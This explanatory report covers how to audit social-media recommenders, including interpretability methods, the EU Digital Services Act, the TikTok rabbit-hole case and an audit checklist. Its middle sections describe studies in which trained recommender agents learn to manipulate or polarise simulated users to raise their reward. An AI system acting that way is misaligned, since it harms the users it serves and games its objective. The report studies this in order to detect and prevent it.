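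Political parties had similar complaints. In a 2019 internal report, Facebook's researchers wrote that parties in the EU, Taiwan and India felt the change had "forced them to skew negative" in their posts, according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*. An outside report that year, summarised by Nieman Lab (2021), found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive subjects such as abortion and guns, and that the angry reaction dominated many pages.

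None of this is a removal test. BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in how Facebook ranked its articles, parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own tone, and politics might have become angrier in 2018 anyway. The weight on comments is still a good candidate for testing, because the complaints name it and agree on the direction of its effect. According to Newser's summary, Zuckerberg resisted some proposed fixes because he feared they would reduce engagement.

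The weight on the angry reaction provides better evidence because Facebook eventually removed it. By September 2020, reactions were worth between 0 and 2 points, and the angry reaction was worth 0. *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds* notes that the change had no effect on engagement. Problematic content then fell, as critics of the weight had in effect predicted.

Facebook had valued reactions highly because posts with many of them tended to keep users engaged, so ranking angry posts lower should have reduced engagement. Apparently it didn't, so reactions may have been a sign of an engaging post without being a good reason to promote one. However, the weights of other reactions had also fallen from five. To attribute the improvement to the anger weight alone, Facebook would have to publish a comparison between users for whom it changed only that weight and users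 for whom it changed nothing.

Meta spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CNN, in a report carried by Canal Meio, that Facebook did significant research and tested various versions of the ranking before launching the 2018 change, and that the goal was to improve people's experience. That may well be true, but tests before launch could have measured comments and time spent within weeks, while publishers and parties needed months to learn which posts the new formula rewarded. A test on a small share of users would also have given them little reason to change what they posted.

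### Looking inside the ranking model

If an effect comes from the model itself, there may be no named weight that an auditor can set to zero. A neural network represents a user's history as a long list of numbers, each of which usually reflects a mixture of many things. Interpretability researchers try to separate this mixture into recognisable concepts. If one of these were "road accidents", an auditor could remove it and see whether the model still recommended the same videos.

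A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network trained on the first one's internal numbers. It converts each list into a longer one whose entries, called features, are mostly zero, and then tries to reconstruct the original list. Training minimises

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the features' activations)

where an activation is the value of a feature, and λ sets the price of using one. A higher λ leaves fewer features active, which makes them easier to interpret but the reconstruction less accurate.

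Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, tried this on a small transformer trained to predict the next film in a user's history. They trained the recommender on 60% of the training users in MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and an autoencoder with 2,048 features on the other 40%. They gave the recommender no information about genre.

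The researchers first checked that the autoencoder had kept the information the recommender uses. The film a user rated next was among the top ten recommendations 17.4% of the time with the original numbers and 17.2% with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. About 102 features were active at a time.

They then looked for features that matched genres. The best feature for horror correlated with the genre at 0.71 and was active for 88.5% of horror films in the histories. The best feature for crime correlated at only 0.29 and was active for 34% of crime films. The average correlation over 19 genre labels was 0.44. Some concepts therefore nearly have their own feature, while others are spread across many.

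Finally, the researchers set a chosen feature to a new value, reconstructed the list and let the recommender continue from there. They report that raising a genre's feature brought more of that genre into the recommendations and lowering it brought less. Within a small model, this meets the standard for an explanation, because the feature is a named component and changing it had the predicted effect.

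An auditor could not yet do the same for Marta. Films come with genre labels, but somebody would have to label thousands of videos as distressing before looking for a matching feature. If the concept were spread across several features, as crime is, removing the best one would leave most of the concept in place, and the auditor might wrongly clear the model. Showing that a feature can push horror films into a list also does not prove that it did so for a particular user. To test that, the auditor would have to run the user's real history with the feature at its normal value and again at zero, using the reconstruction both times so that its small errors cancel out.

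A deployed feed adds steps between the model's predictions and what users see. The film model had three layers and made one kind of prediction, whereas a feed ranker predicts many actions, which the weights then combine. Sourcing and filters decide which posts the ranker can score. Removing an accident feature might halve the predicted watch time of accident videos and still leave them at the top, if no other post on the shortlist scored well.

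Many recommenders also have a different structure, in which the prediction depends on how well a list of numbers for the user matches another for the item. A small error in reconstructing either list can distort the match. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (2025) therefore trains the autoencoder to preserve the predictions as well as the lists. It found features for genre, popularity and trends over time in two common types of recommender, but describes its attempts to change recommendations as preliminary. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) still calls the use of these methods on recommenders relatively unexplored.

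Outsiders can try them on X's small Phoenix model, which is closer to a real feed. The live model may represent the same concepts differently, so a feature found in the small one would only be a lead. But an auditor who found an accident feature there could ask X to look for its counterpart in the live model, set it to zero for a sample of past requests, and report how many accident videos drop out of the first 50 places.

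## Testing whether a recommender changes its users' preferences

An auditor who finds an accident feature in the ranking model may still not know whether Marta already liked accident videos or came to like them because of the recommender. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because training rewards extra clicks wherever they come from.

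### Planning for the next click or for many

A myopic ranker shows whatever is most likely to get the next click. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of actions, so the system can show items that get fewer clicks now if they lead to more clicks later.

Suppose a feed shows Marta two videos, one after the other. She clicks on a cooking video with probability 0.5. She clicks on her first accident video with probability 0.4, but seeing it strengthens her taste for them, so she clicks on a second one with probability 0.8.

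| First video | Second video | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Cooking | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Cooking | Accident | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| Accident | Cooking | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| Accident | Accident | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |

The myopic ranker shows cooking both times. A ranker trained on total clicks shows two accident videos, because it loses 0.1 clicks on the first and gains 0.3 on the second. It would still do so if later clicks counted for less in training, as long as each counted for more than a third of an immediate click.

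A myopic ranker can also change users' tastes. If Marta's initial probability of clicking on an accident video were 0.55, the myopic ranker would show her one because she would be more likely to click on it than on a cooking video. Her taste for accident videos would grow just the same, but that growth would not have affected the ranker's choice.

An auditor can't identify a change in taste from rising click rates alone. Suppose tastes never change and every user clicks on 50% of cooking videos, but half of users click on 80% of accident videos and the other half never click on any. A long-horizon ranker with no data on which users are which can show everyone one accident video, then show another to those who clicked and a cooking video to the rest. This yields 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02 expected clicks per user, slightly more than the 1.00 from showing two cooking videos. The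 click rate on accident videos doubles from 40% to 80% only because the second one is shown just to people who already liked them.

### Unit tests for hidden incentives

Software engineers use unit tests to check one small property of a program at a time. Krueger and colleagues built two to find out whether a learning method that should ignore the future does so. They call an incentive hidden if a system could score better by behaving in a certain way but would not learn to do so, however long it trained. They worry that an engineer could change the training method for some other reason and accidentally reveal the incentive.

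One test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or defect, so that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next, much as showing Marta an accident video reduces clicks now and brings more later. The agent's assigned goal is to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should always defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates. In the other test, a model predicts two random numbers and can make one of them easier to predict in future by guessing the other badly.

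Agents trained with ordinary methods passed both tests. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that has been cooperating tends to have a higher score at selection, so its behaviour gets copied, even though no individual learner looks ahead. Larger populations and more frequent selection made failure more common.

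Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs without any such selection. The researchers had set it to ignore future rewards, but the agent usually repeated its last move, so it tended to credit cooperation with points that earlier cooperation had earned.

These failures matter to an auditor because a company's claim that its model only predicts the next click may not rule out that the recommender changes users' preferences. If the company tries many versions of a myopic ranker for a month each and keeps the one with the most engagement, it is also selecting over a longer period than the ranker optimises for. Krueger and colleagues did not test this case, and a month may be too short for this selection to matter.

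In a toy simulation of a news recommender, showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, and users who saw articles they didn't care about became less likely to return. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The additional change appeared only once accuracy exceeded 60%.

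The researchers also tried a remedy called context swapping, which keeps moving each learner to a different copy of the environment so that the benefits of its investment go to another learner. This worked well in the unit tests but not in the news recommender, so a repair that passes a simple test may still fail in a feed.

### Simulated "user tampering"

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) distinguish between a recommender that could learn to manipulate its users and one that has learned to. Tampering is "learnable" if the system can affect users' opinions and would get more reward by doing so. The system "exploits" tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

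The researchers trained a Q-learning agent to make 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing between left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. A "strong left" user began by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. They programmed one kind of influence, loosely based on studies of polarisation, in which each article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

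The agent learned a strategy with three phases. For left-wing users, it began with left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their politics. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, although these got few clicks, before switching to left-wing ones for the second half of the session. It did the reverse for right-wing users. Centrists, whom it had no way to polarise, mostly got centrist articles.

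The strong-left user would click on about 12 of 30 left-wing articles if their click rate stayed the same. If showing eight right-wing articles were enough to raise that rate to the limit, the agent could expect 0.8 clicks from those eight and 16.5 from the other 22, or 17.3 in all, a gain of about five.

A simpler rule, which picked articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that a recommender could do well without tampering, but that training led to tampering anyway. The comparison is imperfect because the simpler rule also polarises users to some extent, since about three of its ten random articles come from the opposing side. A more direct test would retrain the agent with the polarising effect switched off. If the retrained agent stopped showing opposing articles in the second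 phase, the original agent must have been showing them for their effect on users.

### Estimating preference shifts before deployment

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that a company could run before it releases a new ranker. The auditor trains a neural network on logs of the lists users saw and the items they chose, so that it can estimate each user's preferences and predict their next choice. The auditor then simulates the new ranker, adding each predicted choice to the user's history before predicting the next, and checks how the estimated preferences have changed.

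The auditor also needs a standard for judging the result. Carroll and colleagues define a set of "safe shifts", which are changes they trust not to be especially harmful, and measure how far the new ranker departs from them:

shift = engagement under the user's current preferences − engagement with the same items under the "safe" preferences

One version of the safe preferences is the set the user started with, and the other is the set the user would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random. The table gives average engagement over 1,000 simulated runs.

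| Preferences used to value the chosen items | Myopic ranker | Long-horizon ranker | Long-horizon ranker with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon ranker got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but it led users to choose items they would have got nothing from if their tastes had not changed. The myopic ranker shifted preferences in the same direction, but less strongly.

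The third ranker's training added the lower two rows to the engagement score, so its better results there are expected. Carroll and colleagues describe its loss of engagement as slight. Its engagement is 30% lower than the unpenalised long-horizon ranker's, which a company might not consider slight, but only about 8% lower than the myopic ranker's.

These figures rely on the simulated users' true preferences, which nobody has for real people. When the researchers evaluated the unpenalised long-horizon ranker using the preferences their network estimated, the shift relative to a random feed was 3.53 instead of 8.58. The penalised system still ranked above the unpenalised one. A company could therefore use this method to compare two rankers, but should not rely on its estimate of how much either would change people.

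Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation to reward manipulation. Simulated users with certain tastes made more predictable choices, so a recommender could raise engagement by steering users towards those tastes. The simulation does not show whether the same is true of real users.

### Evidence from real users

The experiments by Krueger, by Kasirzadeh and by Carroll and their colleagues all used simulated users whose preferences the researchers had programmed to change, so they can't show whether a feed changes real people's preferences. Using language models as the simulated users has the same limitation. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 language-model agents browsed a service that recommended only action and horror films. After about 20 pages, they tended to rate those genres higher. This suggests that a language model can imitate people who grow to like what they see often.

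Companies use reinforcement learning in deployed recommenders. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), components of YouTube's system increased watch time by less than 1% in live tests. A gain in watch time could come from better predictions or from changes in users' preferences, so an auditor can't tell from its size whether preferences have changed.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether biased recommendations can change opinions. They built a YouTube-like video platform and, across four experiments, gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations of real videos. The slanted recommendations had no detectable polarising effect. This counts against the idea that a recommender can easily polarise people in a short time, as Kasirzadeh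 and Evans' agent did. It doesn't rule out slower changes, or changes in what people like to watch rather than what they believe.

A much larger experiment produced a lasting change in users' behaviour, but perhaps not in their tastes. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms in spring 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos telling viewers to go to bed. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

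The campaign backfired. Use of the app between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher in the treated group during the campaign, and still 3.6% higher eight weeks later, after the boost had ended. Only 18.5% of the treated group had received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole difference, they nearly doubled night-time use among the people who received one because of the boost.

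Luo and colleagues think the recommender changed more than the users did. In their account, it had rarely shown celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them, so it had no evidence of their interest. The reminders supplied that evidence, and the recommender adjusted their feeds. To separate this from a change in taste, the researchers split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that the user plays

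If the recommender shows Marta 100 accident videos and she plays 20, then shows her 150 and she plays 30, the feed has changed but she still plays a fifth of the accident videos she is shown. If it instead keeps showing her 100 and she plays 40, her taste may have changed.

Celebrity entertainment's share of treated users' recommendations was 1.5% higher than in the control group during the campaign and 0.6% higher over the next eight weeks. But the share of games rose by 3.9% in both periods, which is odd if the recommender had mainly learned that these users were interested in celebrities. Luo and colleagues reply that the categories that gained most were generally those that celebrity fans already watched. A habit of staying up late could also explain part of the result, especially if people watch different things at night.

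The share of videos played also depends on the recommender's choices, not only on Marta's taste. It could rise because the recommender has become better at choosing accident videos she likes, or fall because it now shows her so many that it has to include dull ones.

### How preferences would have changed anyway

Marta's tastes would change even without a recommender. Getting older, buying her first car or living through an ice storm could each make accident videos more interesting to her. To attribute a change to the recommender, the auditor needs a defensible estimate of how her tastes would have developed without it.

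Random assignment solves much of this problem. Suppose a platform randomly assigns similar users to a long-horizon ranker, a myopic ranker or a random feed for three months. Before and after this period, it shows all users the same randomly chosen videos for one day, so the recommender's knowledge of each person can't affect the result. In the first test, users play 20% of the accident videos. In the second, they play 35% if they had the long-horizon ranker, 28% if they had the myopic one and 24% if they had the random feed.

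The long-horizon ranker's effect is then 15, 11 or 7 percentage points, depending on the comparison:

| Compared with | Effect | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Users' initial tastes | 15 points | Includes every effect of age, news and experience |
| A random feed | 11 points | Removes those effects, but a random feed also influences people |
| A myopic ranker | 7 points | Shows what the longer horizon adds, but not any influence the two rankers share |

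Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare the recommender's users with people who had access to all content and could process it unaided. No such people exist, so they chose the random feed, which at least prevents the recommender from selecting content. But few people would keep using a random feed for three months, and those who did might not be typical.

Users leaving can make tastes appear to change on any feed. Suppose 50 of 100 users play 30% of accident videos and the other 50 play 10%, for an average of 20%. If 40 of the less interested users leave, the remaining users' average rises to 27%, although no individual's taste has changed. The auditor should therefore try to test everyone originally assigned, including people who have stopped using the app.

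Users may also have learned something instead of acquiring a new taste. In a field experiment for *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022), Aridor, Kluver and colleagues asked users of the film site MovieLens what they expected of films they hadn't seen. Recommendations changed these expectations, which helped explain what people watched. Someone who watches more horror films after learning that some are good may have the same taste as before. Asking about expectations as well as recording choices helps to distinguish learning from a change in taste.

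Timing matters as well. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their existing preferences, and draws on the psychological theory that people drift back to a baseline after a temporary change. The auditor should therefore repeat the test some weeks after all groups have returned to the same kind of feed. Even then, their feeds may differ if they have followed different accounts, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X. (The roughly 30 videos after which YouTube's sidebar had forgotten an old habit measure the recommender's memory, not the user's.)

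### Which changes are acceptable

A company could fairly object that calling some of these changes illegitimate is a value judgement. A music service that plays jazz until a listener comes to like it has changed that listener's preferences, and the listener may be grateful.

Carroll and colleagues reply that they don't need to define good changes, only to list a few they trust. They treat a large departure from these as a reason to investigate, knowing that this will sometimes flag harmless changes, probably including the jazz example. Someone still has to decide which changes belong on the list.

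Another reply is to judge how the system changes preferences rather than the change itself. Krueger and colleagues note that removing a system's incentive to alter preferences is different from giving it an incentive to preserve them. People can still change their minds because of good arguments or evidence. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) builds this idea into the training objective by treating preferences as a "delicate" part of the world that the system must not use as a means to an end.

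In the two-video example, such a system would value each plan as if seeing an accident video left Marta's taste unchanged. Two accident videos would then count as 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 clicks, so the system would choose cooking, which counts as 1.0. This rule doesn't require anyone to decide whether a taste for accidents is bad. But it would also stop a music service from cultivating a taste for jazz, and it would permit any harmful change that a system caused without counting any benefit from it.

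It is also hard to apply, because the system needs a model of what users would want if it had not influenced them. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics independently of the recommender. A recommender that relied on an outdated model of that user would keep showing too little political content.

Asking users to judge the change doesn't settle the matter either, since Marta might have objected in January to the taste she is happy with in June. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalises this problem by letting preferences before and after a change assign different values to the same event. It compares eight definitions of a system's goal and finds that each can either permit undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical.

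An auditor can still measure changes in preferences separately from judging them. Participants say which changes in their viewing they would welcome, once before the experiment and again at the end. The auditor can then report that the long-horizon ranker raised interest in accident videos by seven points more than the myopic one, and separately report how many of the affected users objected beforehand, afterwards or both times.

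## Access, law and the use of audits as evidence

An experiment that assigns users to different rankers needs the company's cooperation, which most auditors don't have. According to Morosini and colleagues, independent auditors typically have only black-box access, so they can choose the system's inputs and observe its outputs. They can't rerun the ranker for the same user with one fact changed, so they have to compare separate accounts and allow for chance differences between them.

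Access limits what an audit can prove. An auditor without internal access can show that accounts that linger on accident videos are recommended more of them. To show that this happens because of the weight the system gives to watch time, or because the accounts were placed in a test group, the auditor needs internal data that published code does not include.

Platforms can also withdraw access. Milli and colleagues relied on Twitter's data interface in February 2023, and Twitter ended free research access to it later that year. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to track public posts. Auditors who lose an interface can pay for data, record volunteers' screens, or run test accounts that the platform's terms forbid.

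### Terms of service and Sandvig v. Barr

Most large platforms prohibit fake or automated accounts, so a sock-puppet audit usually breaks a contract. Researchers in the United States long feared that it might also be a crime. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, it is illegal to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and prosecutors could argue that breaking a website's terms made the access unauthorised.

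Christian Sandvig, the lead author of *Auditing Algorithms*, and other academics sued the US government over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act because they wanted to use fictitious accounts to test job sites for discrimination. In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), a federal district court in Washington, D.C. held that merely violating a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Act. It then dismissed the case without deciding whether the US Constitution protects such research.

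Morosini and colleagues cite the ruling as a 2018 decision that allowed researchers to violate platforms' terms. This gets the date wrong and overstates the protection. The ruling covers criminal liability under one federal law, and other courts don't have to follow it. A platform can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract, and the ruling has no force outside the United States. Morosini and colleagues also had a law clinic check their plans, which is a better safeguard than relying on the ruling alone.

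### The ethics of test accounts and donated data

Test accounts affect real people. A university ethics board exempted Morosini and colleagues' experiment from full review, and their agents wrote no posts, to limit the effect on other users. But the agents liked a post in about 6% of 243,000 decisions, or roughly 14,600 times. This matters most for posts with few likes, since four agents with the same persona could double the count on a post that has four, and perhaps its reach. An auditor can reduce this effect by signalling interest through watch time where that is enough, and by not liking posts from small accounts.

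Accounts that pose as children need extra rules, because adults may try to contact them. The auditor should switch off messages where possible and decide beforehand when to report such contact to the platform or the police. People who label distressing videos also need limits on how many they watch.

The main danger of donated data is that a log may reveal more than the donor expects. Marta's history may show that she watched videos about debt or miscarriage, and its timestamps show when she sleeps. Deleting her name doesn't make the log anonymous, because hardly anyone else will have seen the same 2,800 videos in the same order. Comments and messages may also identify friends who never agreed to take part. The auditor should remove comments and messages on Marta's device before she sends the file, let her delete anything else, and record only how many entries she deleted. The auditor should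 also decide in advance what to do if a log suggests that a donor is in danger.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Five of its articles matter most to someone auditing a feed.

| Article | What the platform must do | How an auditor can use it |
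|---|---|---|
| 34 | Assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, including how its recommenders influence them | Compare the company's description of a risk with measured exposure |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | Test whether a measure reduces exposure |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year | Check what the contractor tested and what it took on trust |
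| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling | Use that version as a baseline feed |
| 40 | Give regulators and qualifying researchers access to data | Request records that outsiders can't collect |

Under Article 37, the company chooses and pays its auditor. The law has independence rules, such as a ban on fees that depend on the result, but Meßmer and Degeling warned in 2023 that vague standards could encourage "audit-washing", in which a platform uses audits to legitimise what it already does. An auditor might confirm that a risk assessment exists and that the right manager signed it without looking at any feeds. Readers should therefore check whether the auditor ran its own tests.

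The feed without profiling is a convenient baseline but not a neutral one, because the company decides how to order it. The company could, for example, show everyone the most popular videos in their country. Suppose accident videos make up 14% of Marta's personalised feed, 7% of that popularity feed and 3% of all uploads. Amplification is then 2.0 relative to the popularity feed and 4.7 relative to uploads. The lower figure measures only what profiling adds, because the popularity feed also favours engaging videos.

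### Researcher access since 2025

Under Article 40, qualifying researchers can apply directly to a platform for public data, such as posts and their view counts, even if they work for a non-profit organisation instead of a university. For non-public data, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, and study systemic risks in the EU or measures against them.

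A delegated act, a detailed regulation that supplements the law, took effect in October 2025 and sets out how researchers can request non-public data. The researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the application and sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that releasing them would endanger security or trade secrets. The act's examples of data that researchers may request include individual users' exposure histories and the results of tests of new features, both of which Marta's auditor lacks.

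Platforms have resisted even requests for public data. In October 2025 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access to such data (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding*). In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for transparency failures that included obstructing researchers' access to public data. The procedure for non-public data requires more of companies, so an auditor shouldn't plan a project that depends on a quick answer.

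An auditor who obtains a company's data should check it. If 50 donors agree, the auditor can compare the company's record of what they saw with the files the donors downloaded themselves. If a video appears in only one of the two records, at least one record is incomplete.

### The TikTok "rabbit hole" case

On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the Act. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of a type of content the more a user interacts with it. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image, particularly for minors and vulnerable adults. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin,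 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

The Commission alleges that TikTok failed to assess the risk adequately, as Article 34 requires, and to take effective measures against it, as Article 35 requires. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the company's 2025 risk report, in which TikTok acknowledges that repeated exposure to similar videos may harm well-being even when each video complies with its rules. But TikTok gives a single set of ratings to a broad category that includes this risk along with dangerous challenges and social comparison. The report contains little about what users receive after watching a first video, such as how often similar ones follow or whether they become more extreme.

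TikTok rates the risk in this category as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Isola's sharpest criticism is of the evidence for the lower rating, which includes removals of videos that broke the rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. TikTok's main safeguard against repetition, which it calls dispersion, is meant to break up runs of permitted videos. TikTok could remove every forbidden video and still show a user fifty permitted ones about loneliness in a row, so the number of removals can't show whether dispersion works.

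Slaughter and May ask what the Commission needs to prove in their discussion of an earlier case about TikTok's addictive design. The wording of Articles 34 and 35 doesn't require proof that the feed made anyone ill. The Commission can establish a breach of Article 34 by pointing to analysis that TikTok should have done and didn't. Article 35 requires evidence about results, because a measure is effective only if it reduces the risk. A well-designed audit of exposure can supply much of that evidence without measuring anyone's mental health.

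The Commission obtained internal documents and data from TikTok. According to Martin, mental health professionals and specialists in system design also helped it examine some 20,000 videos. Investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including trends such as "SkinnyTok". They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. One official said the tests hadn't required access to the exact algorithm. This is plausible for a claim about what users receive, since an auditor can count repeated videos without knowing the algorithm's weights.

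Outsiders can't yet judge how strong these tests were, because the Commission keeps its methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. The strength depends on how many accounts the videos came from, as well as the number of videos. If 20,000 videos came from 40 accounts with 500 each, and videos from the same account had a correlation of 0.05, they would provide about as much information as 770 independent videos. With the same correlation, 20 videos from each of 1,000 accounts would provide about as much as 10,000.

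Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's press release (IP/26/2361) as stating that TikTok's algorithm prioritises viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something. That claim needs more detail, because in the earlier experiments with cloned accounts, pressing the button to see less of a topic at first outweighed viewing, although the topic returned in five of 15 runs once the accounts began watching it again.

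Both findings could be correct if the button works when people press it every time but not when they press it only occasionally. An auditor could test this by giving cloned accounts the same history of body-image videos, then pressing the button on every such video in some accounts and on one in five in others. All the accounts would play the videos to the end.

In a statement quoted in *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), TikTok called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see. The company can now examine the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Until it decides, an auditor should cite the finding as an accusation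 by an investigator that has seen internal evidence.

The Commission also suggests, among other remedies, that TikTok stop using viewing time to recommend videos. This would be a removal test. If viewing time causes the rabbit holes, runs of similar videos should become shorter for users whose feeds ignore it. They might not become much shorter, because people also tend to like the videos they watch to the end, and likes would still count. TikTok could measure the effect by ignoring viewing time for a random group of adult users. It has run this kind of test before, when it withheld a safety change from about 15 million people in the United States.

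### Checking a specific legal ban

The duties to assess and mitigate risks are broad, but Article 28(2) only forbids platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether TikTok complies. It is the full study behind the KInIT advertising results mentioned earlier.

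They used three pairs of accounts, each consisting of a minor and an adult with the same interests, gender and location. Over ten days the accounts received 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 were commercial. A model that analyses images and text sorted the commercial videos into three groups:

- formal advertisements, which a company pays TikTok to distribute;
- disclosed promotions, which the creator has labelled as commercial;
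- undisclosed promotions, which the creator should have labelled but didn't.

The researchers then measured how often a promotion's topic matched the account's interest. Minors saw few formal advertisements, and these showed no sign of profiling. Profiling in the disclosed and undisclosed promotions minors saw was five to eight times as strong as in the formal advertisements shown to adults.

TikTok appeared to comply with Article 28(2) because the Act counts something as an advertisement only if somebody pays the platform to promote it. An auditor who used the everyday meaning of "advertisement" would have wrongly reported a legal breach. EU consumer law already bans hidden marketing, but Solarova and colleagues found no EU law that specifically requires platforms to prevent such videos from being delivered to minors based on profiling. They want lawmakers to widen the definition of an advertisement.

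The evidence of compliance is weaker than the evidence of the gap, because a small number of advertisements gives an audit little chance of detecting profiling. Suppose the minors' accounts received 30 formal advertisements, and one in ten would match their interests by chance. If secret profiling doubled that rate, the auditor would expect six matches instead of three. But six or more matches would occur about 7% of the time even without profiling, so a typical result would not be significant at the 5% level.

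The result for promotions could arise without anyone at TikTok aiming advertising at children. The system may treat a beauty influencer's paid video like any other beauty video and recommend it to people who watch such videos. This would still be profiling, because the system would be using a child's behaviour to infer the child's interests. With only three pairs of accounts, the audit can't show how widespread the pattern is.

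### When the platform reacts to the audit

A platform may recognise test accounts and treat them differently, either to fight spam or to look better. It may also change its system during a study for unrelated reasons, as Meta did during the 2020 election experiment. An auditor can detect both problems by repeating the test and comparing the results with real users' data.

Suppose the auditor runs new pairs of seeded and unseeded accounts in each of five weeks, and the seeded accounts' share of accident videos exceeds the unseeded accounts' share by 10, 11, 9, 2 and 1 percentage points. The average difference, 6.6 points, is well below the results for the first three weeks and well above those for the last two. Something changed after the third week, and a single run would not have shown it.

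The auditor then looks at logs donated by people whose viewing resembled that of the seeded accounts. If the share of accident videos in those logs also dropped in the fourth week, the platform probably changed its system for everyone, or the supply of videos changed. If only the test accounts' feeds changed, the platform may have detected those accounts. An imperfect match between donors and test accounts could explain a constant gap between the two groups, but is less likely to explain one that appears suddenly.

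Keeping the method secret makes it harder for the platform to detect the audit accounts, but it also prevents others from checking the audit. Meßmer and Degeling want audit reports to contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work. An auditor can have both secrecy and reproducibility by depositing the full protocol with an independent reviewer before the audit begins and publishing it after retiring the accounts.

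### A checklist for judging an audit

In an invented example, a campaign group audited a video app using six accounts. Three accounts watched every accident video to the end, and the other three skipped every video. Each account received 200 videos in one day. Accident videos made up 15%, 24% and 33% of the watchers' feeds and 4%, 9% and 14% of the skippers' feeds. The group announced that the app "floods vulnerable users with crashes" and reported a difference of 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of four points.

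| Item | What a good report states | The six-account test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The surface, users, content and quantity, all fixed in advance | Measured exposure, but announced a finding about vulnerable users |
| Baseline | What the feed is compared with, and why | Accounts that skipped everything, which few people do |
| Accounts | Their number, ages, locations, devices and seeding, and any exclusions | Six accounts on one office network, which the app could have linked |
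| Variation | How much identical accounts differ | Treated 1,200 videos as independent |
| Labels | A written definition, and error rates for each group | One labeller, who knew which accounts were watchers |
| Rival causes | Which other explanations the design rules out | Ran the watchers in the morning and the skippers in the evening |
| Date | When the test ran, and what else happened then | The day after a motorway pile-up |
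| Replication | Repeated runs, shared data and a comparison with real users | None |

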